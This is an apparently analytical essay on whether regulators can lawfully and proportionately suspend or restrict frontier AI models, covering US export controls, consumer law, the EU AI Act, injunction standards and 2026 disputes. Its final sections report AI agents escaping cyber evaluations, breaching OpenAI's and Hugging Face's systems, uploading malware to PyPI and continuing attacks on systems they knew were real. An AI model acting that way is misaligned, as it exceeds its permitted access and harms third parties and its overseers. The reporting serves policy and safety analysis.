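# Whether suspending or restricting large AI developers' products is a proportionate remedy

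## What a regulator can stop, and what makes a remedy proportionate

A suspension order temporarily takes an AI model or product out of use for all or most users. A restriction is anything short of that, such as an order to block one function, shut out one group of users or stop one kind of development work. Agencies and courts have long used both against cars and medicines. In 2026 American authorities imposed or sought such orders against frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In June the US government issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. In September Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction (an order that stops conduct before the case is decided) against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Walker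 and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

The official who signs an order restricting an AI developer, or the judge who reviews it, has to decide whether it is proportionate. A proportionate order serves a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, goes no further than necessary, and does no more harm than good. The official or judge must first establish what the order would stop, because "halting OpenAI" could mean ending a training run, closing an app to teenagers, or shutting down the company.

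### From training to public service

The earliest stage a regulator can stop is training. In pre-training, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A run of that size is fairly easy to forbid because it is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Stopping it also hurts no existing users, since nobody outside the company depends on the model yet. A pause at this stage is practicable, as Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI had recently announced one for its most capable models until it had more safeguards and "alignment improvements" (better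 agreement between what a model does and what people intend).

It is less clear where training ends. After pre-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and with rewards for good answers, which takes much less computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 capability gains had come increasingly from this later work, and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models. Outsiders can also improve a finished model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for pulling back models after release, points out that researchers keep finding ways to get more from an existing model by giving it tools or better prompts. An order against "new models" therefore has to define "new". A definition that covers only the big pre-training runs would let the company go on improving the model it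 already has, while one that covers every update would probably block safety fixes as well.

An order suspending a public product does not stop the developer from using its models internally. Developers usually use a model inside the company before releasing it, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be deployed there first. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly using highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Some law does not cover internal models either. The EU's AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from its definition of a general-purpose model (European Commission, *Article 3*). A regulator also cannot stop the use of a model it does not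 know about, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them and what safeguards apply.

The June directive restricted some use inside Anthropic. It barred every foreign national from the two models, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Those terms would have allowed American staff to keep using the models. That gap matters little if the concern is what attackers might do with a public model. But an order that allows internal use is inadequate if the concern is that the model will escape its developer's control, because the escape would start inside the company.

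Many developers then give a small group of customers access first. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. An authority that intervenes at this stage can control who gets the model and how fast access expands. Stopping the release at this point also disrupts little, because few people have built anything on the model. O'Brien and colleagues give two older examples: Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, both before other businesses had come to rely on them.

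Once the model is a public service, people reach it through an app or through an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. It is a hosted model, meaning that its weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. An order can therefore take effect almost at once. Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access for all users. A host can also take much smaller steps, such as banning an account, capping requests per hour, filtering dangerous outputs, or sending a repair to every user at the same time.

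This stage is hard because withdrawing a model can harm those who rely on it. Anthropic says the model in dispute had been released to hundreds of millions of people by June. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the applications customers have built, and that in some industries this could lead to loss of life or serious economic harm. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls shutdown "a relatively extreme action" and asks for ways to protect the services that depend on a model when someone has to withdraw it.

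### Why published weights are different

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run such an open-weight model, and the developer can no longer cut off access. Sites that host downloads, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can remove their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes that as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install repairs, and users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for such models.

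After an open-weight model is published, an authority can still forbid companies within its reach to sell access to it, or forbid the developer to publish the next version. It cannot get the weights back, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks spread across borders, where a national order has little force. An authority that wants to stop such a model therefore has to act before publication, based on a forecast of harm without any record of it. This is uncomfortable for a court, which will want evidence. It also means that the same evidence can justify waiting to restrict a hosted model but acting early against an open one.

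A hosted model can also become an open one unintentionally, if its weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Suspending a model does not reduce this risk, because the weights remain on the developer's servers.

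### Suspension, restriction and recall

People use "recall" loosely in disputes over AI products, but Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines it as any measure aimed at returning an AI system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. This is broader than the recall of a car or a toaster, which means that the goods go back to the maker or get repaired. The same article defines withdrawal as preventing a system already in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

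Both definitions concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as ChatGPT that combine models with an interface and filters, and do not mention the models themselves. However, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where this is "necessary and appropriate". Anthropic objected in June to "recalling a commercial model" over what it regarded as a minor flaw.

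Recalling a hosted model and suspending it both make it unavailable at first, but a suspension is meant to end. A well-drafted suspension states what the company must do or show before the product can return. O'Brien and colleagues list shutdown measures ranging from a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it, which is a suspension in this sense, to decommissioning, which can include physically destroying the equipment. A suspension with no end date and no return condition is close to a permanent ban, and whoever reviews it should weigh it as one.

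### What the order is aimed at

Orders differ in their target as well as their timing. "Halting the business" could describe any of these:

- An order against a model. The June directive named two, and access to all of Anthropic's other models continued, so customers had something to fall back on.
- An order against a function. A company might have to remove web browsing, or the option of retraining the model for a customer's own purposes, while everything else stays up.
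- An order against a group of users. Florida wants minors off ChatGPT. The group can be as small as one person: in *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026), a plaintiff asked a San Francisco court to make OpenAI cut off a single user and ensure that he had not opened new accounts.
- An order against a line of research. Florida's other request, as Stan (2026) describes it in *Stop calling it safe*, is that OpenAI build no new models without independent guardrails. Current adult users would lose nothing at first; the cost would fall on products that do not exist yet.
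- Action against a whole company. The nearest American example is the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement statute historically reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal judge found it likely to be unlawful retaliation for speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* Even that was a fight over government purchasing, and would not in itself have closed the company.

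An order's proportionality has to be judged by its effects once the company has complied, because its wording is a poor guide to its breadth. As written, the June directive was aimed at foreign nationals, but it became a suspension for everyone because Anthropic concluded that it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Limits on particular users work only if the company knows who its users are. O'Brien and colleagues note that paying customers are easy to identify, while people who reach the model through somebody else's app may not be.

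### The four questions, tried on a heater

Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere use some version of four questions to test whether a government measure is proportionate. The questions are easier to explain with a simpler product than AI. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 portable electric heaters, and some have a switch that sticks when it should cut the power after the heater tips over. Two of the heaters have started fires. It is January, and a safety agency is considering banning their sale and use.

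The agency first needs a legitimate aim, such as preventing house fires. Protecting a local competitor or punishing a manufacturer for criticising the minister would not qualify. Most measures pass this test easily, and its main use is to expose those whose stated aim is a pretext.

The next test is suitability, which the ban passes if it would reduce fires, even if it would not prevent all of them. It might not help much if the owners switch from the heater to an old paraffin stove.

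A remedy passes the necessity test only if no milder measure would work about as well. Suppose a regulator bans a product because some units have a bad switch. If every bad switch came from one factory batch, banning only those serial numbers would work as well at a fraction of the cost, so the general ban would fail the test. A warning sticker would be milder still, but if people ignore stickers, that option doesn't count against the ban because it wouldn't be similarly effective.

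If the bad switches are spread through every batch and there is no quick repair, the ban is necessary, but it may still be disproportionate. The last question is balance, where the agency weighs the fires the ban would prevent against the harm to households that have no other heating in January. The agency might do better to supply replacements first, or to stop sales now and end use in April.

An AI model is a harder case for at least two reasons. The agency can count fires and heaters, but it often has to forecast the harm somebody might do with a model. A suspension is also easier to carry out than a heater ban, which depends on thousands of owners obeying, because the host of a model can disable it for everyone in an evening. The broadest measure will therefore often be the quickest to order, which is a reason to examine more closely whether it is necessary.

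American courts seldom use the word proportionality in these cases, but they consider many of the same questions. A federal judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether irreparable harm is likely without the order, how the hardships to the two sides compare, and whether the order would serve the public interest. Courts address necessity through a separate principle, that an injunction should burden the defendant no more than is needed to give the plaintiff full relief. They start out reluctant to grant injunctions. When a man asked the Vermont courts to block software updates that he believed would destroy four "autonomous presences", the court began from the rule that an injunction is an extraordinary remedy, not routinely granted unless the right to it is clear. An agency that acts under its own statutory powers, as the government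 did in June, does not have to meet the test for an injunction before it acts.

The first question is therefore whether the authority has the legal power to act, because if it doesn't, the analysis can end there. The second is how serious the danger is, and in particular the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. The third is what effect the order would have, including whether users and attackers would simply switch to another model and whether a rival would release the next one anyway. Only then is it worth comparing a suspension with narrower measures and weighing the drawbacks of whatever remains against the benefits. These steps can be applied to the June directive and the Florida motion. Both also raise the question of who should have the power to stop a model, which neither can settle alone.

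## Who can order a suspension, and what they must show

No American law gives an official a general power to suspend an AI model because it is dangerous. An official who wants to stop one must rely on a law written for another purpose, usually controlling the export of military goods or protecting consumers. The European Union has a power written for AI models, but could not use it until August 2026. Each of these laws sets its own conditions for an order, and an order that does not meet them is unlawful even if the danger is real.

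| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | What it can stop | Speed | How a company can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | US Commerce Department | A national-security or foreign-policy need to control an item | Access by foreign persons, in the US or abroad | Same day, by letter | A claim that the order breaks the Constitution or exceeds the statute |
| FTC Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An unfair or deceptive practice | The practice, by court injunction or the agency's own order | Days or weeks in court; often over a year inside the agency | Oppose the motion, then appeal |
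| State consumer law | State attorneys general | Much the same as for the FTC | The practice, by court injunction | Days to months | Oppose the motion, then appeal |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | Missing or false safety documents, unreported incidents, broken safety promises | Nothing; fines only | An ordinary lawsuit | Defend the lawsuit |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general and a new state office | The same, plus failure to file a disclosure statement | Unregistered operation, though the stated penalty is a fine | A lawsuit or agency hearing | Defend the case |
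| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | A model's availability in the EU | Probably weeks or months | Sue in the EU's General Court |
| GDPR, Article 58 | National data-protection authorities | Unlawful use of personal data | The data use, and any service that depends on it | Days, if urgent | Sue in the national courts |

The times are rough, since judges set their own timetables and most of these powers have little history with AI models.

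### Export controls

The US Commerce Department can act fastest. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a licence before goods, software or technology leave the country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021) lets the department impose the requirement on everyone by regulation, or on one company "by specific notice".

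Exporters call that notice an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends these letters to chip companies, telling them they need a licence to deal with particular Chinese customers who may be involved in weapons programmes. The letters are private and need no judge's approval. Wilfully disobeying one can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

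The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by another law firm, Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was the Commerce Department's authority to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation covering items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

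Both grounds can be challenged. The most basic question is whether giving someone access to a hosted model is an export. The customer receives the model's answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department authority over remote access. That suggests the department lacks this authority now, although legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm existing powers.

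It is also unclear whether the law covers models. An earlier rule had controlled model weights, but the June letter treated the model itself as the controlled item. The statute's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not specify that item. The section on emerging technologies poses another problem because it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a notice and comment period.

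The third weakness is that the letter covered every foreign person in the world, while the military-intelligence rule applies to specific countries. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do in cyberattacks. An order limited to users in the countries the rule covers would have been much easier to defend.

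Export law is also a limited basis for a national suspension, because its definition of a foreign person excludes American citizens and permanent residents. They lost access under the June letter only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users quickly enough. Export law is the wrong law to use if the government's real concern is what Americans might do with a model.

The Act contains something close to a proportionality test. The U.S. Code states that the government should use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary". It notes that unilateral controls are less effective on items widely available abroad, and requires the department to set up a process for checking whether foreign equivalents make a control ineffective. However, the Act also exempts most of the department's decisions from the Administrative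 Procedure Act, under which companies normally challenge federal agencies for acting unreasonably. Courts will therefore rarely be able to enforce the department's duty to be proportionate.

A company can still argue that the order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute. The second argument is hard to win because the Supreme Court, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), confined it to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. A company could cite the Act's ban on controlling items that sanctions law protects, which include "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 two federal courts relied on that protection to block restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. It is still unclear whether the protection covers a chatbot's answers.

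Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, challenged the June letter in a Washington court and asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after the complaint. The suspension had lasted 18 days. Courts can seldom rule on a novel question that quickly, and they usually have little left to decide once an order is lifted. For a short suspension, the agency's own care before it acts may be the only effective check.

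### Consumer-protection law

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

These definitions make it easier to challenge part of a product than all of it. If a company falsely advertises its chatbot as safe for children, the natural remedy is to stop the advertisement or make the chatbot safe. The unfairness test also weighs harms against benefits, and a general-purpose chatbot with millions of satisfied users has large benefits, while a feature that sends sexual messages to 13-year-olds has almost none. The FTC has stopped uses of AI before. It barred the pharmacy chain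 Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, for example, but that order also covered only one use of a technology by one company.

The FTC can hold its own hearing and order a company to stop the practice, and the company can then challenge the order in a federal appeals court. This process is usually too slow for an emergency. Under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can instead ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The words "about to" could apply to future models, but the FTC would need evidence of a specific upcoming violation, not just a general worry about where the technology is heading.

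State attorneys general can use similar laws. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act lets the state ask a court to stop anyone who has violated it or is likely to, and requires judges to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret the federal ban. But the Act does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. If a chatbot contributed to a suicide, the state would have to base its case on what the company told consumers or how it sold the product, or use a different law.

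State suits also raise the problem of how far an order should reach beyond the state. A state court with jurisdiction over a company can order it to change what it does elsewhere, because the order binds the company itself. But a judge will want to know why one state's consumer law should decide what engineers in California may build, especially if the suing state's residents have not yet seen the product.

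### What California and New York added

California and New York have passed laws specifically on frontier developers, but those laws provide little power to stop a dangerous model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not authorise anyone to suspend a model. The attorney general might argue that a violation also breaks California's general unfair competition law, which allows injunctions, but a judge would probably order the company to comply with SB 53 before ordering it to suspend a model.

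New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction. The governor negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the old text and dropped both provisions. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

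Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, so although the rule sounds like a licensing system, the company does not have to show in it that the model is safe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a business above the rule's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

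The Act leaves other legal remedies intact. New York's attorney general can separately ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, and could presumably do so against a developer that refused to register, though the developer could end the case by registering.

These laws could help by providing evidence. A New York developer will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The new office can share both with other government bodies. Breaking a published safety framework is also a violation in both states. If a company promises not to release a model above some danger threshold and then releases one anyway, the fine may be small, but the broken promise could support a deception case under the consumer laws, which allow a court to grant an injunction.

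Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers, before training the largest AI models, to have a way to shut them down fully and to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have let the attorney general seek injunctions. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

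### The European powers

Article 93 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains the clearest power anywhere to take a general-purpose model off a market. The consolidated text of July 2026, which includes that year's Digital Omnibus amendments, shows no change to the article.

The European Commission can request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, such as documenting the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The text attaches no extra condition to this last request, although it is the most drastic. A court would probably read one in, because otherwise the Commission would need more evidence to ask for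 a better filter than to ask for the model's removal.

The Commission's power is stronger than the word "request" implies, because a provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission cannot switch off a model itself, so a provider willing to risk the fine could keep the model running while it fought the case.

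The EU procedure is slower than an American export letter. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", and if the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety rules, which require the authority to state its exact grounds and, except in urgent cases, give the provider at least ten working days to respond. The provider can then sue in the General Court and ask it to pause the measure during the case.

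Data-protection law offers a quicker route. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a national authority to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban" on the processing of personal data. Italy's authority used the GDPR against ChatGPT in 2023. In urgent cases, an authority can take provisional measures in its own country for up to three months, even if another country's authority normally supervises the company. A chatbot can hardly operate without processing what its users type, so a ban on processing can amount to a suspension. But the authority has to find a problem with personal data, so it can't use the GDPR against a model whose only fault is that it writes effective malware.

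### The test for an injunction

An authority that has to go to court must persuade a judge to act before a trial. In federal court the leading case is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Conservation groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales and dolphins. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must satisfy all four parts of the federal test (success, irreparable harm, hardships and the public interest), and that irreparable harm must be likely. The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of such harm, which the Court considered too lenient. It removed the restrictions that the Navy was challenging because the need for realistic training outweighed any irreparable harm to the animals.

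This test is a poor fit for catastrophic risks. Suppose an expert testifies that a model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill ten thousand people in the next year. The expected loss is 200 lives, which is a strong reason to act. But harm with a 2% chance is not "likely", and a judge who followed *Winter* strictly would have to refuse the order. The government could argue that exposing people to the risk is itself the injury. That seems right as policy, but the argument would be hard to win. Harms already happening to identifiable people, such as children, are easier to prove even if they are much smaller in total.

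The FTC may have an easier task. Section 13(b) requires the judge to weigh the equities and consider the agency's likelihood of success, and does not mention irreparable harm. But in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), a case about a different agency, the Supreme Court held that judges should use the traditional four-part test, which includes irreparable harm, unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The wording of section 13(b) is arguably clear enough to displace that test.

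Florida's courts use a slightly different test. The plaintiff must show that it is substantially likely to succeed, that irreparable harm is likely, that it has no adequate remedy at law (in practice, that money paid later would not fix the problem), and that the order would serve the public interest. The balance of hardships is not a separate requirement, so a company that wants to stress the damage to its users has to do so under the public interest. Florida appeal courts have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when a public body is enforcing a law that protects the public. That presumption would help the state with the element that is hardest to prove for a new technology, but the state would still have to show that the company is probably breaking the law.

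### Free speech

An American order against a chatbot must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. A cautious official should assume the First Amendment applies.

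How much the government must then prove depends on why it is acting. If the order targets what the model expresses, a court will apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means. If the reason has nothing to do with the message, the court applies intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a burden on speech that is not substantially greater than necessary. A court may well apply intermediate scrutiny to an order against a model that produces working attack code, because the worry is what the code does to a computer. An order aimed at a model's conversations about suicide looks more like a restriction on content.

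The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States, where about 170 million people used it, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and unanimously upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, because preventing China from collecting data on so many Americans was an important interest unrelated to speech. TikTok proposed milder measures, such as limits on data sharing, but the Court said this standard does not require the government to choose the least restrictive option.

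So the size of an audience does not make a product immune. But the case is of limited help to a regulator. Congress had legislated after years of investigation, while an AI suspension would probably come from one official or judge. TikTok could also stay open by changing owner, an option that a suspension order does not offer if it sets no conditions for return. And the Court stressed that its ruling concerned a particular combination of foreign control and scale, and that a law aimed at another speaker would need its own analysis.

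Injunctions face a stricter rule than statutes. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about a Florida court's limits on protests outside an abortion clinic, the Supreme Court held that even a content-neutral injunction must burden "no more speech than necessary". That is very close to the European necessity test. A somewhat overbroad ban on a chatbot can survive review if a legislature enacts it, but a judge who imposes the same ban by injunction should expect an appeals court to ask about each milder alternative.

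### Orders against a single company

Most of the orders at issue here name one company. The government may have a good reason to start with that company, but there is a risk that it is using the order as punishment.

In February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the US government designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. A federal judge initially found this likely to be unlawful. In August, her final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), struck down the designation as retaliation for speech, a denial of due process and a misuse of the statute the government had relied on.

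The evidence of pretext was unusually strong. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The official negotiating the contract with Anthropic wrote it, although the rules assigned the risk assessment to someone else. The main risk it cited was that Anthropic would disable or alter its models during a military operation, which the company had no technical means of doing. Days before the designation, the defence secretary had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services.

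Two other findings by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California matter more for ordinary suspensions, where the motives will usually be less obvious. The statute allowed a designation only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The secretary had stated that they weren't, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any, and the court refused to accept the statement alone. The court also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before acting. The government can skip this step in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group would move its money if warned, but it has to show the urgency. This rule comes from the Constitution, so it could also matter for export letters, even though they are exempt from ordinary administrative law. The government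 would have a better case for skipping notice if attackers could immediately exploit a dangerous flaw in a public model than if it had been in a contract dispute for months.

The ruling may not settle the matter. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, a 2018 law on procurement security, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its systems by two votes to one. The majority found that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), published in a lawyers' journal, has since argued that the full court will probably rehear the case. The two courts reached opposite results on much the same facts, which suggests that the choice of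 statute and the judges' willingness to defer on security can decide a case. Both cases concerned government purchasing, where the government has more freedom than when it stops private people from using a product.

European courts have a more settled method for this problem. In *Fedesa* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice considered a ban on using certain hormones to fatten livestock, and set out the test that EU courts still use. It covers the same ground as the four questions in the heater example. The drug makers argued, as AI companies might, that the ban would create a dangerous black market, that better information for consumers would be enough, and that the financial losses would be excessive. The court upheld the ban because, in a field that called for political judgement, it would intervene only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate". This deference often makes the test less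 strict in practice than its wording suggests.

A court can strike down an order for singling out one firm, even under a deferential standard. In 2009 the British Treasury ordered the UK financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because its services might help finance Iran's nuclear programme. Although the aim was clearly legitimate and the subject was national security, a majority of the UK Supreme Court struck the order down in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The court found the order arbitrary and disproportionate because the risk came from the nature of international banking, and the Treasury could not explain why it had restricted Bank Mellat but not other Iranian banks that posed a similar risk. It also held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before issuing the order.

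An AI company that has to withdraw its model over a flaw its competitors share can raise the same objection. Just Security notes that Anthropic described the vulnerabilities behind the June letter as minor and common to other models, and that the government had not explained why it chose this company. The objection is weaker under American law, where a company claiming unequal treatment generally loses if the government can offer any rational reason for the distinction. TikTok lost because its ownership and size set it apart. An official who wants to suspend one developer's model should be able to identify a comparable difference, such as a capability rival models lack or a safeguard that only this one is missing, and should write it down before signing the order.

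## How to judge whether the danger is serious enough

A lawful order can still be disproportionate if the danger is slight or arises somewhere the order doesn't cover. By December 2026 officials could cite plenty of alarming evidence about frontier models, but most of it came from tests, and much of it is a poor reason to take a product away from the public.

### Where each kind of harm arises

People who want a model stopped may fear that users will misuse it, that it will act against its instructions, or that it will harm the developer's customers, and addressing each danger requires a different legal order.

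Misuse requires someone who means harm and can reach the model, so the harm arises once outsiders have access, whether through a public app, an early-access programme, or published or stolen weights. An order has to cut off that access or disable the dangerous function. The danger also depends on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

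Researchers use the term misalignment when a model acts against its instructions, for example by breaking out of a test environment to finish a task. This doesn't require a malicious user, or any outside user, so it can start as soon as a model can take actions on a computer, which is often during training or testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates catastrophic harm from misalignment as more likely to come from use of the company's models inside the company than from customers' use. Anthropic had not released its most capable model as of the report's cut-off date in July, so an order against its public products would not have covered that model. An order aimed at misalignment has to govern how the company trains, tests and uses its models.

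Consumers are harmed through the publicly available product, for example when a chatbot encourages a distressed teenager's harmful thoughts or misleads someone about their health. Florida alleges this kind of harm to minors. An order to address it has to change how the product works for the people it is hurting, which may mean removing a feature or excluding an age group.

Some cases fall under more than one heading. After an update in late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could produce sexualised images of real women and minors. One estimate reported by TIME put the rate at 6,700 images an hour. This was misuse, but it depended on a feature of a consumer product, and the people in the images may never have used Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the whole chatbot, though an order to disable only the image feature would have targeted the same harm.

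### Incidents inside the companies

The most serious incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models with reduced safeguards. The models were working as agents, able to plan and carry out long series of actions on a computer. They got out of the test, compromised OpenAI's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face's systems (Underhill, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*). Hundreds of agents had coordinated through a message board to improve their performance on the test, according to *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the campaign at about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days.

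Suspending ChatGPT that month would not have prevented any of this. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity, and the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was being tested at the time, not serving a customer. OpenAI states in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's assessment of its own product, but its planned repairs also concern the laboratory. They include tighter network controls for research, better confinement of running models, and monitoring of the reasoning that models write as they work. A useful order would have kept such tests off the open internet until someone had checked the containment.

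An official might still want to suspend the public product as leverage, since a company that is losing revenue will fix its laboratory quickly. But the suspension would also harm customers who had no part in the problem, and a judge applying the necessity test would ask why the order could not address the laboratory directly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

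When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. This is evidence against treating these cases as accidents by a model that believed it was in a simulation and so did not expect to hurt anyone. Anthropic nevertheless thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems plausible, and it is another reason to direct an order at the tests.

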